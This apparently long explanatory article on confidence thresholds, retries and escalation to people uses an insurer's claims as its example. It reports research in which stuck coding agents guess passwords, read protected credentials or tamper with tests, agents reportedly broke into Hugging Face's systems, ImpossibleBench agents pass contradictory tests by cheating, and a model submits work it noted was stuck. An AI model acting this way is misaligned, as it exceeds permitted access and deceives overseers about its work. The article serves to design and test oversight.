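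A wrong refusal can also cost more than a wrong payment, because the policyholder may appeal or put off treatment. If a wrong payment costs 100 euros and a wrong refusal costs 400, the system may still pay by itself when it is at least 90% sure, but it should refuse by itself only when it is at least 97.5% sure.

*Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) also proposes handling cases differently depending on the answer. Two language models sort each patient's message by urgency, and the system accepts the result only if they agree. Depending on the pair of models, they disagreed on 32.0% to 42.7% of cases, which would go to a person. The paper suggests that the system might accept an agreed recommendation of self-care, subject to audit, while people continue to check every message labelled urgent or an emergency. This protects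 against false alarms better than against missed emergencies, because an emergency that both models overlook would be among the accepted cases, where the audit is the main safeguard.

### One threshold can serve some groups worse

A threshold that improves accuracy on average can still fail particular groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and texts in which models tend to rely on a misleading clue. For example, X-rays that show fluid around the lung often also show a chest tube, because doctors use the tube to treat it. A model that has learned to rely on the tube can miss the fluid in patients who haven't been treated yet.

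As Jones and colleagues raised the confidence threshold, average accuracy improved on all five datasets. But when the model identified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy fell for the group where it was already lowest. Within that group, more confident answers were more likely to be wrong. When the model judged whether one sentence followed from another, accuracy rose for every group, but by different amounts. When it answered only the half of the cases with the highest confidence scores, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst.

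Jones and colleagues compared each model with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them without regard to group. The worst group did better under the hypothetical model, so rejection alone did not explain the unequal gains. Training the models to reach similar accuracy in every group largely solved the problem, but it required group labels. The models were small by current standards. Language models can also learn misleading clues, but the size of the effect may differ.

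Suppose 50 of the insurer's 850 accepted cases each day come from clinics abroad, and the system gets 20% of them wrong. These claims account for 10 of the 25.5 daily mistakes. The error rate for the other 800 is 1.9%, and the average stays at 3%. If the foreign claims have scores around 0.97, a higher threshold won't catch them, and the scores will still look calibrated overall. Checking 50 foreign claims would reveal the problem, because the margin of error is only about 11 points. Sending all the foreign claims to staff would cost 500 euros a day and save 1,000.

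### Letting the model apply the threshold

The insurer could have ordinary code compare each score with 0.90, or it could let a language model decide whether to act or ask. Many agents make this decision themselves by default. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured where eight models switch between acting and asking.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used records of human decisions on hotel bookings, loans, offensive comments and films. In one task, the model predicted whether a lender had approved an application. The prompt included the accuracy of a simple rule on such cases, for example that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made its prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. By varying the stated accuracy, they could estimate the level at which a model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

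| Model family | Model and implicit threshold | Model and implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | mini: 53% | nano: 91% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9B: 56% | 397B: 81% |
| Mistral | Small 24B: 85% | Mixtral 8x7B: over 100% |
| Llama | 4 Maverick: 92% | 3.3 70B: over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were always right. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted its threshold. The prompts used to produce these figures gave no costs, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. Each threshold is also the midpoint of a noisy curve, so it shouldn't be read as a sharp limit.

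The practical risk is that changing models can change the threshold. If the models behaved the same way on claims, an insurer that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would lower its threshold by 38 points without changing its instructions, and few claims would reach staff. If it used Llama 3.3 70B instead, staff would review most claims.

A model's confidence did not predict its threshold either. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that Mixtral 8x7B overestimated its accuracy but still escalated readily. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average and was right 78% of the time, but its estimates for individual kinds of case ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

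Telling the model how bad a mistake is helps, mainly when the model also reasons at length. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong answer carried four times the penalty of escalating, which puts the right threshold at 75% confidence. They counted how often each model chose the option with the lower penalty.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
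| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Even under the best conditions, GPT-5-mini made the higher-cost choice about one time in eight. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. It then made the lower-cost choice almost every time, including on the film data, which was not in its training data.

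But the prompt had given the fine-tuned model the accuracy figure. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed it, the model made up a figure, typically between 75% and 85%, and applied the same arithmetic. Its rate of right choices fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% at a cost ratio of four, where the exact figure matters most. The training had taught the model a calculation that one line of code can do without error, but not how to tell when it was likely to be wrong.

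### Whether a model notices what is missing

The reason to let the model help decide when to escalate is that it may notice gaps that nobody wrote a rule for. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, tested this ability. They took 300 programming and database tasks that strong models could usually solve, and had specialists add three to five obstacles to each by removing a necessary fact, making a request ambiguous or adding a contradiction. One task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining how short a quick stop is.

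The agents had a tool for asking a person, played by a language model. The model revealed the missing fact only if the question was about one of the obstacles, and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant. An agent could not complete a task without resolving every obstacle, and guessing almost never worked.

Trinh and colleagues scored the questions with Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of questions that concern a real obstacle, and recall is the share of obstacles that the agent resolves by asking. Ask-F1 is low if either one is low. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five obstacles has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

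| Model | Tasks | Completed with full information | Completed when it must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
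| GPT-5.3-Codex | Programming | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

A task counts as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeds. Strict scoring explains part of the fall in completion. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each of four independent obstacles resolves all four in about 14% of attempts. But the agents also missed many gaps, as the recall figures show. On programming tasks, all four models resolved less than 40% of the obstacles.

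The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing and worked from wrong assumptions, while Claude Opus 4.6 often detected a problem. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

Image-reading models have a similar weakness, which matters for the folded bill. The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find* describes ProactiveBench, a test of 22 such models. In one set of images, the models identified 98.3% of objects in plain view, but accuracy was 8.2% when something blocked the view and the model could have asked the user to move it. Some models seemed better at asking, but they also made useless requests, such as asking to rewind the video when the image was a sketch.

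Newer models do better on Trinh and colleagues' test, but in May *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) still found a large gap in commercial coding tools. Stronger instructions to ask raised completion from 7% to 53% for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, but only from 3% to 15% for Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7. An instruction that helped one tool could make another worse, so the insurer would have to retest its wording whenever it changed models.

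In June, the best model on Scale Labs' public ranking, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, was Claude Opus 4.7, which completed 27.67% of tasks. By October, Scale Labs listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.32%, apparently on the same measure. The original finding that no leading model came close to its full-information results is therefore out of date. Part of the improvement may be specific to the test, because 200 of the 300 tasks are public. Trinh and colleagues also showed that rewarding a smaller model for relevant questions improved both its questions and its completion rate. Training on database tasks improved results on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that models can learn the skill in general.

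Other tests may be harder. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching*, the best of eleven recent models scored 43.1% on research questions with hidden ambiguities when the prompt didn't warn of them, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 39.8%. The eleven did not include the models at the top of Scale Labs' October ranking.

### Dividing the work between model and code

Code applies the same threshold to every claim, but it can only act on what it receives. No simple check would have found that "quick pit stop" was undefined, because that gap appears only once someone tries to answer the question. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the databases, its recall fell from 61% to 11%, so checking the instructions before work begins would probably miss most such gaps.

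The insurer can use both. The model gives each decision a score and reports anything that is missing or contradictory. Code then escalates every claim that has a score below 0.90 or such a report. The model can add claims to the queue but cannot remove any. If the model writes in its reasoning that it is stuck, the code should treat that as a report. This would have caught the failures in which Claude Opus 4.6 noted a problem and carried on.

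Shaikh gives further reasons for keeping the score separate from the rule. If the price of a review rises from 10 to 15 euros, the insurer only has to change the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85, whereas a model trained to make the whole decision would have to be retrained. Staff can also read the score in the log and see why the system did or didn't escalate.

A cautious model may report a problem with nearly every claim. The insurer can measure this by counting how many reports lead staff to correct a decision. A missed gap costs the insurer as much as ten unnecessary questions, so reports are worth having if at least one in ten prevents a mistake. That is a much lower standard than Ask-F1's, which gives precision and recall equal weight.

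This difference can change which model is best. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex had a higher Ask-F1 than Claude Opus 4.6. But suppose each question costs 10 euros, each missed gap costs 100, and each relevant question resolves one gap. GPT-5.3-Codex would then cost about 8,070 euros per 100 gaps and Claude Opus 4.6 about 7,860. Claude asks more needless questions, but it saves more than they cost by missing fewer gaps.

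## How retries can defeat a threshold

Retries suit transient faults, such as a dropped connection, but they cause problems when the same retry rule also covers uncertainty. If the whole photograph arrived and the insurer's system is still unsure, nothing has failed, and running the system again only gives it another chance to return a confident answer.

### When a retry is right

Ordinary code can usually recognise a transient fault from the error message, but the step must also be safe to repeat, as reading a photograph is and paying a claim is not. If the insurer sends a payment order and the bank's reply gets lost, the system can't tell whether the bank has paid. The usual solution is to give each order a unique number so that the bank can recognise and ignore a repeat.

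Retries need a fixed limit because they add work when a service is already failing. Suppose the insurer's document server can handle 100 requests a minute and normally receives 80. During a short fault, every request fails and may be retried up to three times, so the server could receive 320 requests a minute. Most of them fail again, and the overload can continue after the original fault ends. A limit of one retry would halve that peak to 160.

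Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, studied 22 outages that kept themselves going in this way. Retries sustained more than half of them, including one at IBM that lasted over three days. That share is approximate because Huang and colleagues relied on public incident reports, some of them vague, and treated retries as one sign of such an outage.

Finally, the system should record every attempt, with its answer, its score and the reason for trying again. If it keeps only the last attempt, a claim whose answer changed from "refuse" at 0.62 to "pay" at 0.93 looks the same as one that got "pay" at 0.93 on the first attempt.

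### What three retries do to the insurer's threshold

Suppose an engineer at the insurer tries to shorten the review queue by letting the system retry each of the 150 doubtful claims up to three times and act on the first score above 0.90. Assume the worst case first, in which each retry has a 30% chance of scoring above 0.90 whether or not its answer is right. Assume also that 60% of the answers are right, as before.

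The chance that a claim fails all three retries is 0.7³, or 0.34. About 99 of the 150 claims therefore pass, and about 39 of those decisions are wrong. The table shows how the result depends on the number of retries, assuming reviewers make no mistakes.

| Retries allowed | Accepted cases | Wrong decisions | Error rate of accepted cases | Escalations | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 850 | 25.5 | 3.0% | 150 | 4,050 euros |
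| 1 | 895 | 43.5 | 4.9% | 105 | 5,400 euros |
| 2 | 926.5 | 56 | 6.1% | 73.5 | 6,345 euros |
| 3 | 948.5 | 65 | 6.8% | 51.5 | 7,005 euros |
| No limit | 1,000 | 85.5 | 8.6% | 0 | 8,550 euros |

With three retries, the system decides 95% of claims alone instead of 85%, and its error rate more than doubles. The 39 extra errors cost about 3,900 euros a day, while reviewing the 99 extra claims it decides alone would cost about 990. Even if reviewers were right only 80% of the time, review would cost about 2,960 euros, including the cost of their mistakes.

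With no limit on retries, the result is the same as having no threshold. The threshold is still 0.90, but the insurer calibrated it on single attempts. When a retried claim scores above 0.90, the system's answer is right only 60% of the time.

### If the scores carry some information

Real scores are usually somewhat higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose a retry scores above 0.90 in 40% of cases when its answer is right and in 15% when it is wrong. On average, 30% of retries still score above 0.90, so about 99 claims still pass, but only about 20 of those decisions are wrong. Those errors cost about 1,970 euros, still twice the price of the reviews.

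Retries would break even at an error rate of 10% among the newly accepted decisions. If 40% of the answers are wrong before the threshold is applied, a right answer would have to be six times as likely to pass as a wrong one to reach that rate. On first attempts across all 1,000 claims, it is only about three times as likely, since 90% of right decisions and 30% of wrong ones score above 0.90. The threshold works well on first attempts largely because most claims are easy, and it does much worse on a group with 40% wrong answers.

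The insurer can't assume that a score is equally informative for every type of claim. *Jev-ToM* (2026) tested a model on several sets of questions about what people know and believe, with a cut-off of 0.90. On each of two sets, the model kept about 47% of its answers. Of those, 1.8% were wrong on one set and 34.9% on the other.

### If the attempts resemble each other

So far, each retry has produced a new answer with a 60% chance of being right. Suppose instead that the system reaches the same answer on every attempt, as it might with a smudged digit, and only the score varies. It is right for 90 of the doubtful claims and wrong for 60. On each attempt, a right answer still has a 40% chance of passing and a wrong answer 15%.

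| Retry | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions accepted | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 36 | 9 | 20% |
| Second | 21.6 | 7.7 | 26% |
| Third | 13 | 6.5 | 33% |

The claims with right answers pass sooner, so each further retry draws on a group with a larger share of wrong answers. In total, 94 claims pass and 23 of the decisions are wrong. If the scores also stayed the same on every retry, no claim would pass, and the retries would only waste time.

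Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real models. They had language models write short programs repeatedly until one passed a set of basic tests, then checked that program with more thorough tests. The share of faulty programs among those that passed the basic tests rose with the number of attempts. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the hard tasks that remained, a program that passed was more likely to be faulty.

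Stroebl and colleagues also scored the outcomes. A working program earned one point, a faulty one that passed lost up to eight, and giving up earned nothing. When a faulty program lost four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. When the penalty for a faulty program was high enough, it was best not to try at all. The insurer's penalty is relatively larger than any in the experiment. Accepting a wrong answer costs 90 euros more than a review would have, nine times the 10 euros saved by accepting a right one without review.

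The models studied are old, and the faulty share rose much faster for some than for others. The tests also came from outside the model, whereas the insurer relies on the system's own score. But the mechanism applies beyond programming, to any task with a mix of easy and hard cases and a check that sometimes passes a wrong answer.

### Judging all the attempts together

Keeping the most confident of several attempts is an established technique. *Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026) describes many versions of it under the name best-of-N. The technique may well find a better answer than a single run. But the highest of four scores is partly luck, so the insurer can't meaningfully compare it with a threshold it set for a single run.

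If the insurer runs a doubtful claim several times, it should combine all the results. One simple way is to average the chance that each run gives to the same answer. Suppose four runs on the folded bill produce a refusal at 0.62, a payment at 0.93, a refusal at 0.70 and a payment at 0.55. The chances for payment are then 0.38, 0.93, 0.30 and 0.55. They average 0.54, so the claim goes to a person. Even if all three retries had favoured payment with a score of 1.00, the average would be only 0.845, because the first refusal still counts. The average is a new kind of score, so the insurer has to calibrate it on settled claims that went through the same four runs.

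It makes sense to escalate a claim when the runs disagree, but there is less reason to accept an answer just because they agree. If each run is independently right 60% of the time, all four runs agree on only about 23 of the 150 claims, and about four of those shared answers (16%) are wrong, which is still too many at the insurer's prices. Six runs would have to agree to bring the error rate below 10%, and more if the runs tend to make the same mistakes.

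*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports a small, exploratory test of a combined score. A model answered 100 questions several times and took a vote on each. A small statistical model then used signs such as the agreement among the answers and their length to estimate the chance that each vote was right. The vote was right on 62 questions, including 47 of the 50 with the highest estimates and 15 of the other 50. At the insurer's prices, it would pay to accept the top half and review the rest. The paper also offers more sampling or a larger model as alternatives to human review, but either would bring back the retry problem unless the earlier votes still counted.

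*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a stricter rule for a person checking a language model's claim. The person starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/q each time the claim passes a check, where a false claim has at most a chance q of passing. If the claim fails any check, the person rejects it. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, which keeps the chance of accepting a false claim to at most δ.

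With q = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, a claim needs two passes, since 1/0.3² is 11.1, which is above the threshold of 1/δ = 10. A false claim passes both times at most 9% of the time. Under the insurer's retry rule, failures don't count and one pass is enough, so a wrong answer with the same 30% chance gets through at least once in three retries 66% of the time. The proof allows for a model that adapts its answers, but the chance that a false claim passes must stay at or below q whatever happened in earlier attempts. If the system reads the same photograph the same way twice, a wrong answer that passed once will probably pass again, so the second pass adds almost no evidence.

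No method of combining attempts can correct a mistake that they all share. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems and found that, for many of them, the right answer appeared only rarely. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) measured a model's confidence by how little its answers varied over repeated runs, and counted stable wrong answers as "dangerous overconfidence". The insurer does better to send most of its 150 doubtful claims straight to a clerk, who can ring the clinic, than to retry them.

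### When a model can see its earlier mistakes

Retries can also make the answers worse. A language model bases its answers on its context, the text it receives as input, which in a long task includes its own earlier output.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how earlier errors affect later steps. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

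To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. They measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an answer as right if the model correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Very large models were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they too got worse when errors were added.

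By contrast, the versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering were as accurate with a history full of errors as with a clean one. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models didn't refer back to their earlier answers while reasoning, which may explain the result. Telling models to check their previous work did not reliably prevent earlier errors from lowering accuracy, because the checks used up space in the context and sometimes introduced new errors.

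The running total is an artificial task, and the result depends on how hard each step is. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used a counter that the model only had to raise by one, and the count held up where the running total had failed. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed agent runs on three benchmarks with more realistic tasks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures looked similar, though those figures depend on what they counted as a repeated mistake.

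*Contextual Drag* (2026) tested something closer to a retry by showing models wrong solutions to the problem they were about to solve. Current reasoning models tended to make errors with a similar structure, even when the context marked the earlier solution as wrong. This is compatible with the good results for the reasoning versions of Qwen3, because those models saw wrong answers to earlier steps, which they could ignore, while a complete wrong solution offers a line of reasoning to follow. Extra training and cleaning up the context both helped, but neither restored performance to the level of a fresh start.

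A retry should therefore normally begin with a fresh context that contains the bill and the policy but not the earlier refusal. This also makes the attempts more independent, so agreement between them is stronger evidence. Sinha and colleagues tried something similar by showing a model only its most recent turns, and the model stayed accurate for longer. That works for a running total, where only the latest figure matters, but an agent halfway through a claim may still need to know what the clinic said in step three. The insurer would have to keep the confirmed facts and drop the failed reasoning.

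Giving the model a fresh context for a retry must not erase the record of earlier attempts. The model can work without that record, but the code that applies the threshold needs all of it to avoid treating every retry as a first attempt.

### The Tempe crash

A car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, lost part of its record in this way. On the evening of 18 March 2018, it struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with one operator on board to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

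| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
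| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |

The system normally used an object's earlier positions to predict where it would go. But whenever the classification changed, it treated the object as new and ignored those positions. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and kept detecting her as she crossed, but each time it reclassified her, it lost the evidence that she was moving towards the car's lane.

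The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, when it could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. To prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms, Uber had programmed it not to brake for one second in such cases, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The car covered about 19 metres during that second, and the operator got no alert until 0.2 seconds before the impact.

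The operator had been looking down, with a television programme streaming on her phone, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It estimated that full braking would have stopped the car in time if it had begun at least two seconds before the impact. An alert 4.2 seconds before the impact, when the classification changed for the second time, would have left the operator about two seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake. It is uncertain whether a distracted person could have done that, and an alert whenever a classification changed twice might have sounded so often that operators began to ignore it.

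This case resembles a retry in that the history of earlier judgments was lost. The system judged the same object repeatedly, and each changed judgment was a sign of doubt, just as a refusal followed by a payment is a sign of doubt about the folded bill. But the system didn't count the changes or report them to the operator. By the time it raised the alarm, the person who was supposed to act had no time left.

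The comparison fails in other respects. The insurer's system rereads the same photograph until a score passes a threshold, whereas the car received new sensor data with every classification, so it was reasonable for the classification to change. The one-second delay was more like a hold than a retry, but waiting is safe only if nothing gets worse in the meantime, and the car was travelling at more than 40 miles an hour.

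Keeping the history might not have been enough. The software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, and even when it briefly kept a classification, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane. Uber later changed the software to keep earlier positions after a reclassification, allow for people crossing anywhere, and brake without the delay. In Uber's own simulation, the new version braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the crash. But the simulation tested the updated software as a whole, so it can't show how much the retained history contributed.

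## Agents that keep trying when only outside help will do

A limit on retries works only if the code can recognise a retry, and an agent that plans its own steps can try something slightly different each time. Suppose the insurer's agent looks up treatments in the clinics' online records, and one clinic's system refuses the login because the insurer's contract has lapsed. This is a persistent fault, since only the clinic can restore access. The agent may still try other ways to get in, then enter the most likely treatment so that it can complete the claim form. No step exactly repeats an earlier one, so a retry counter never reaches its limit.

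### Why an agent treats an obstacle as a puzzle

Developers train many coding agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding them when their code passes a set of tests. Suppose the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for anything else. An agent that stops to ask for help earns nothing, so trying again has a higher expected reward even if the chance of passing is one in 1,000. If the developers also gave a reward of 0.2 for a justified request for help, the agent would earn more on average by asking whenever its chance of passing was below 20%.

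*Knowing When to Stop* says this kind of training causes over-persistence, its term for carrying on after the evidence shows that only outside help will do. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers did not train any models. It also can't be the whole explanation, since some of the eight models they tested almost never ran out of steps.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI's review listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of four contributing patterns, according to Gomez (2026) in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* Gomez also cites evidence that training played a part, since probing beyond the permitted environment became more common and earned rewards during one training run behind the model involved.

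### Twelve faults and a marked step

*Knowing When to Stop* introduces ImpasseBench, a test that measures over-persistence. The researchers took 102 solvable software repair tasks and added one of twelve faults to the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent works.

| Faults | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Six persistent faults | The agent may not write to the folder that contains the bug | Try permitted remedies, then ask for help |
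| Three faults that prevent testing | The agent can edit the code but can't read the tests | Save the repair and say that it is untested |
| Two transient faults | The sandbox rejects two calls, then works again | Retry and carry on |
| One mismatch | The reported bug is not there | Check, then report the mismatch |

An agent fails tasks with transient faults if it escalates at the first error, but it can't get past persistent faults without asking for help.

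For each persistent fault, the researchers defined what an agent must have seen to have enough evidence to stop. A program then marked the first step in each run at which the agent had seen it. For the protected folder, the agent must have had an edit refused and either seen that the folder belongs to an administrator or tried and failed to change the permissions. If the sandbox stops responding, the rule requires three failed calls in a row, because the transient version of the fault clears after two. The marked step gives every run a comparable point to count from, though it does not prove that a repair is impossible.

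Eight models attempted the tasks with and without an escalation tool, in 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each. Even without the tool, an agent could end an unfinished task honestly by closing it, marking the result as unverified and explaining why. The tool also let agents send a person a ticket, a structured request for help. It came with an instruction to use it for persistent faults, so the experiment measures the combined effect of the tool and the instruction.

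| Runs with a persistent fault | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of calls after the marked step | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Agent ended the run within ten steps of it | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Agent used up its budget | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Agent made an unsafe request after the marked step | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Agents took about 7.5 steps on average to reach the marked step in both set-ups, so the tool did not help them find the evidence sooner. It did change what they did afterwards, though how much depended heavily on the model.

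| Model | Budget used up without the tool | Budget used up with the tool | Runs with a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 0.5% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% | 12.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 68.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% |
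| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6% | 0.0% | 19.7% |

A limit on identical calls would have stopped only some of the persistent agents. When the sandbox failed for good early in a run, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each made more than 70 further calls on average without the tool. About 79% of Kimi's calls exactly repeated one it had made since the marked step, compared with 6% of Haiku's. A cap on total steps would have stopped both models.

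The two Qwen3-Coder models often didn't use the escalation tool, and the smaller one sent a ticket in only a fifth of its runs. They rarely used up their budgets either, because they usually closed the task and marked the result as unverified. This is honest, but the models hadn't asked anyone to remove the fault. If the insurer's agent did the same, it would close the claim with a note about the clinic's login, then run into the same obstacle on the clinic's next claim.

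### Unsafe requests come late

Some stuck agents tried to guess passwords, read protected credentials or tamper with the tests. The researchers counted these attempts even if the system refused them. In 4,271 pairs of runs, the agent reached the marked step both with and without the tool. Such attempts occurred in 166 of the runs without the tool and 29 of the runs with it. Gemini 3.5 Flash accounted for about 60% of the 166 and for 24 of the 29. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for the other five, slightly more than it had without the tool.

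None of these agents made an unsafe request before the marked step. The researchers also detected none in runs without the tool when the fault was transient or there was no fault. The agents therefore seem to make these requests because they are stuck, not because of a general tendency to break rules.

Part of the fall may reflect shorter runs. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the marked step at step 13 and made its first unsafe request at step 69. If it had stopped by step 50, it would not have made that request. The experiment can't distinguish between agents choosing to act differently and agents having less time to act, so a lower step limit might achieve some of the same reduction.

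### A monitor for agents that ignore the tool

The researchers also tried to help the smaller Qwen model use the escalation tool. They added a monitor, written in ordinary code, that checks the results of the agent's calls for a pattern of evidence. For the protected folder, the pattern has three parts: a refused edit, a sign that someone else owns the file, and a refused attempt to change the file's permissions. When the monitor finds all three for the same file, it adds a message that lists them and offers a partly completed ticket, but the agent still decides what to do.

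In a separate test with five persistent faults and 102 new tasks, the monitor raised the share of runs with an escalation from 16.3% to 42.5%. After each ticket, a script removed the fault and the agent carried on with its remaining steps. The share of runs that ended in a correct repair rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

With the monitor, the script removed the fault in 217 runs, and 111 of those (51%) ended in a correct repair. The model's success rate on tasks without a fault was about the same, so most of the remaining loss came from runs in which the agent never asked for help.

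The monitor's benefit also depended on the fault. When the agent could not write to the source code, the monitor raised escalations from 4 to 79 out of 102. When the sandbox stopped responding, the monitor sent no message, because repeated connection errors don't show whether an outage will last. Escalations in that case were almost unchanged, with 62 without the monitor and 59 with it.

The test did not show that the monitor is harmless on ordinary tasks. Before looking at the results, the researchers required that success on tasks without a fault not fall, and that they be able to rule out a loss of more than three percentage points. Success fell from 50.3% to 49.0%, and they could not rule out a loss of almost 11 points. But the monitor sent no messages in those runs, so the fall was probably due to chance.

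In the insurer's system, a monitor could detect the refused login and open the case itself, just as code already escalates claims with low scores. Escalation would then not depend on the agent recognising that it needs outside help.

GPT-5.6 Terra rated 3,149 tickets from the main experiment without knowing which model had written them, and judged that 74.1% gave the recipient enough information to begin. Nearly all tickets named the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already done or checked. The share with enough information ranged from 52.7% for Kimi K2.5's tickets to 92.1% for Terra's own. Nobody compared the ratings with human judgements, so Terra's lead may partly reflect a bias toward its own writing style.

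### Tests that no honest program can pass

ImpasseBench blocks the work but leaves the goal intact, whereas Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made the goal itself impossible. They changed the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, for example by requiring a function to return two different results for the same input. They told the agents to follow the instructions and not to change the tests. An agent could therefore pass only by breaking the rules, so the share of tasks passed is the cheating rate.

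Letting agents submit again after a failed test raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on unsolvable versions of tasks from real software projects. On the original, solvable versions, it raised the success rate from 80% to 83%.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the share of tasks that are impossible. Accepting a wrong answer costs the insurer nine times what accepting a right one saves. If its agent showed the same changes, repeated attempts would lose money when more than about one claim in 16 was impossible to decide from the file.

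Zhong and colleagues also let agents submit a fixed phrase that flagged the task for a person and ended the run. With this option, the cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, an older OpenAI model. Performance on solvable tasks dropped only slightly. The effect on cheating was much weaker for Claude Opus 4.1.

The effect may be large partly because agents in the original set-up had no real way to stop. They had instructions to stop if the tests were wrong, but the program kept them working for a fixed number of turns and reported each failure back to them. In ImpasseBench, many agents carried on even though they could stop at any time.

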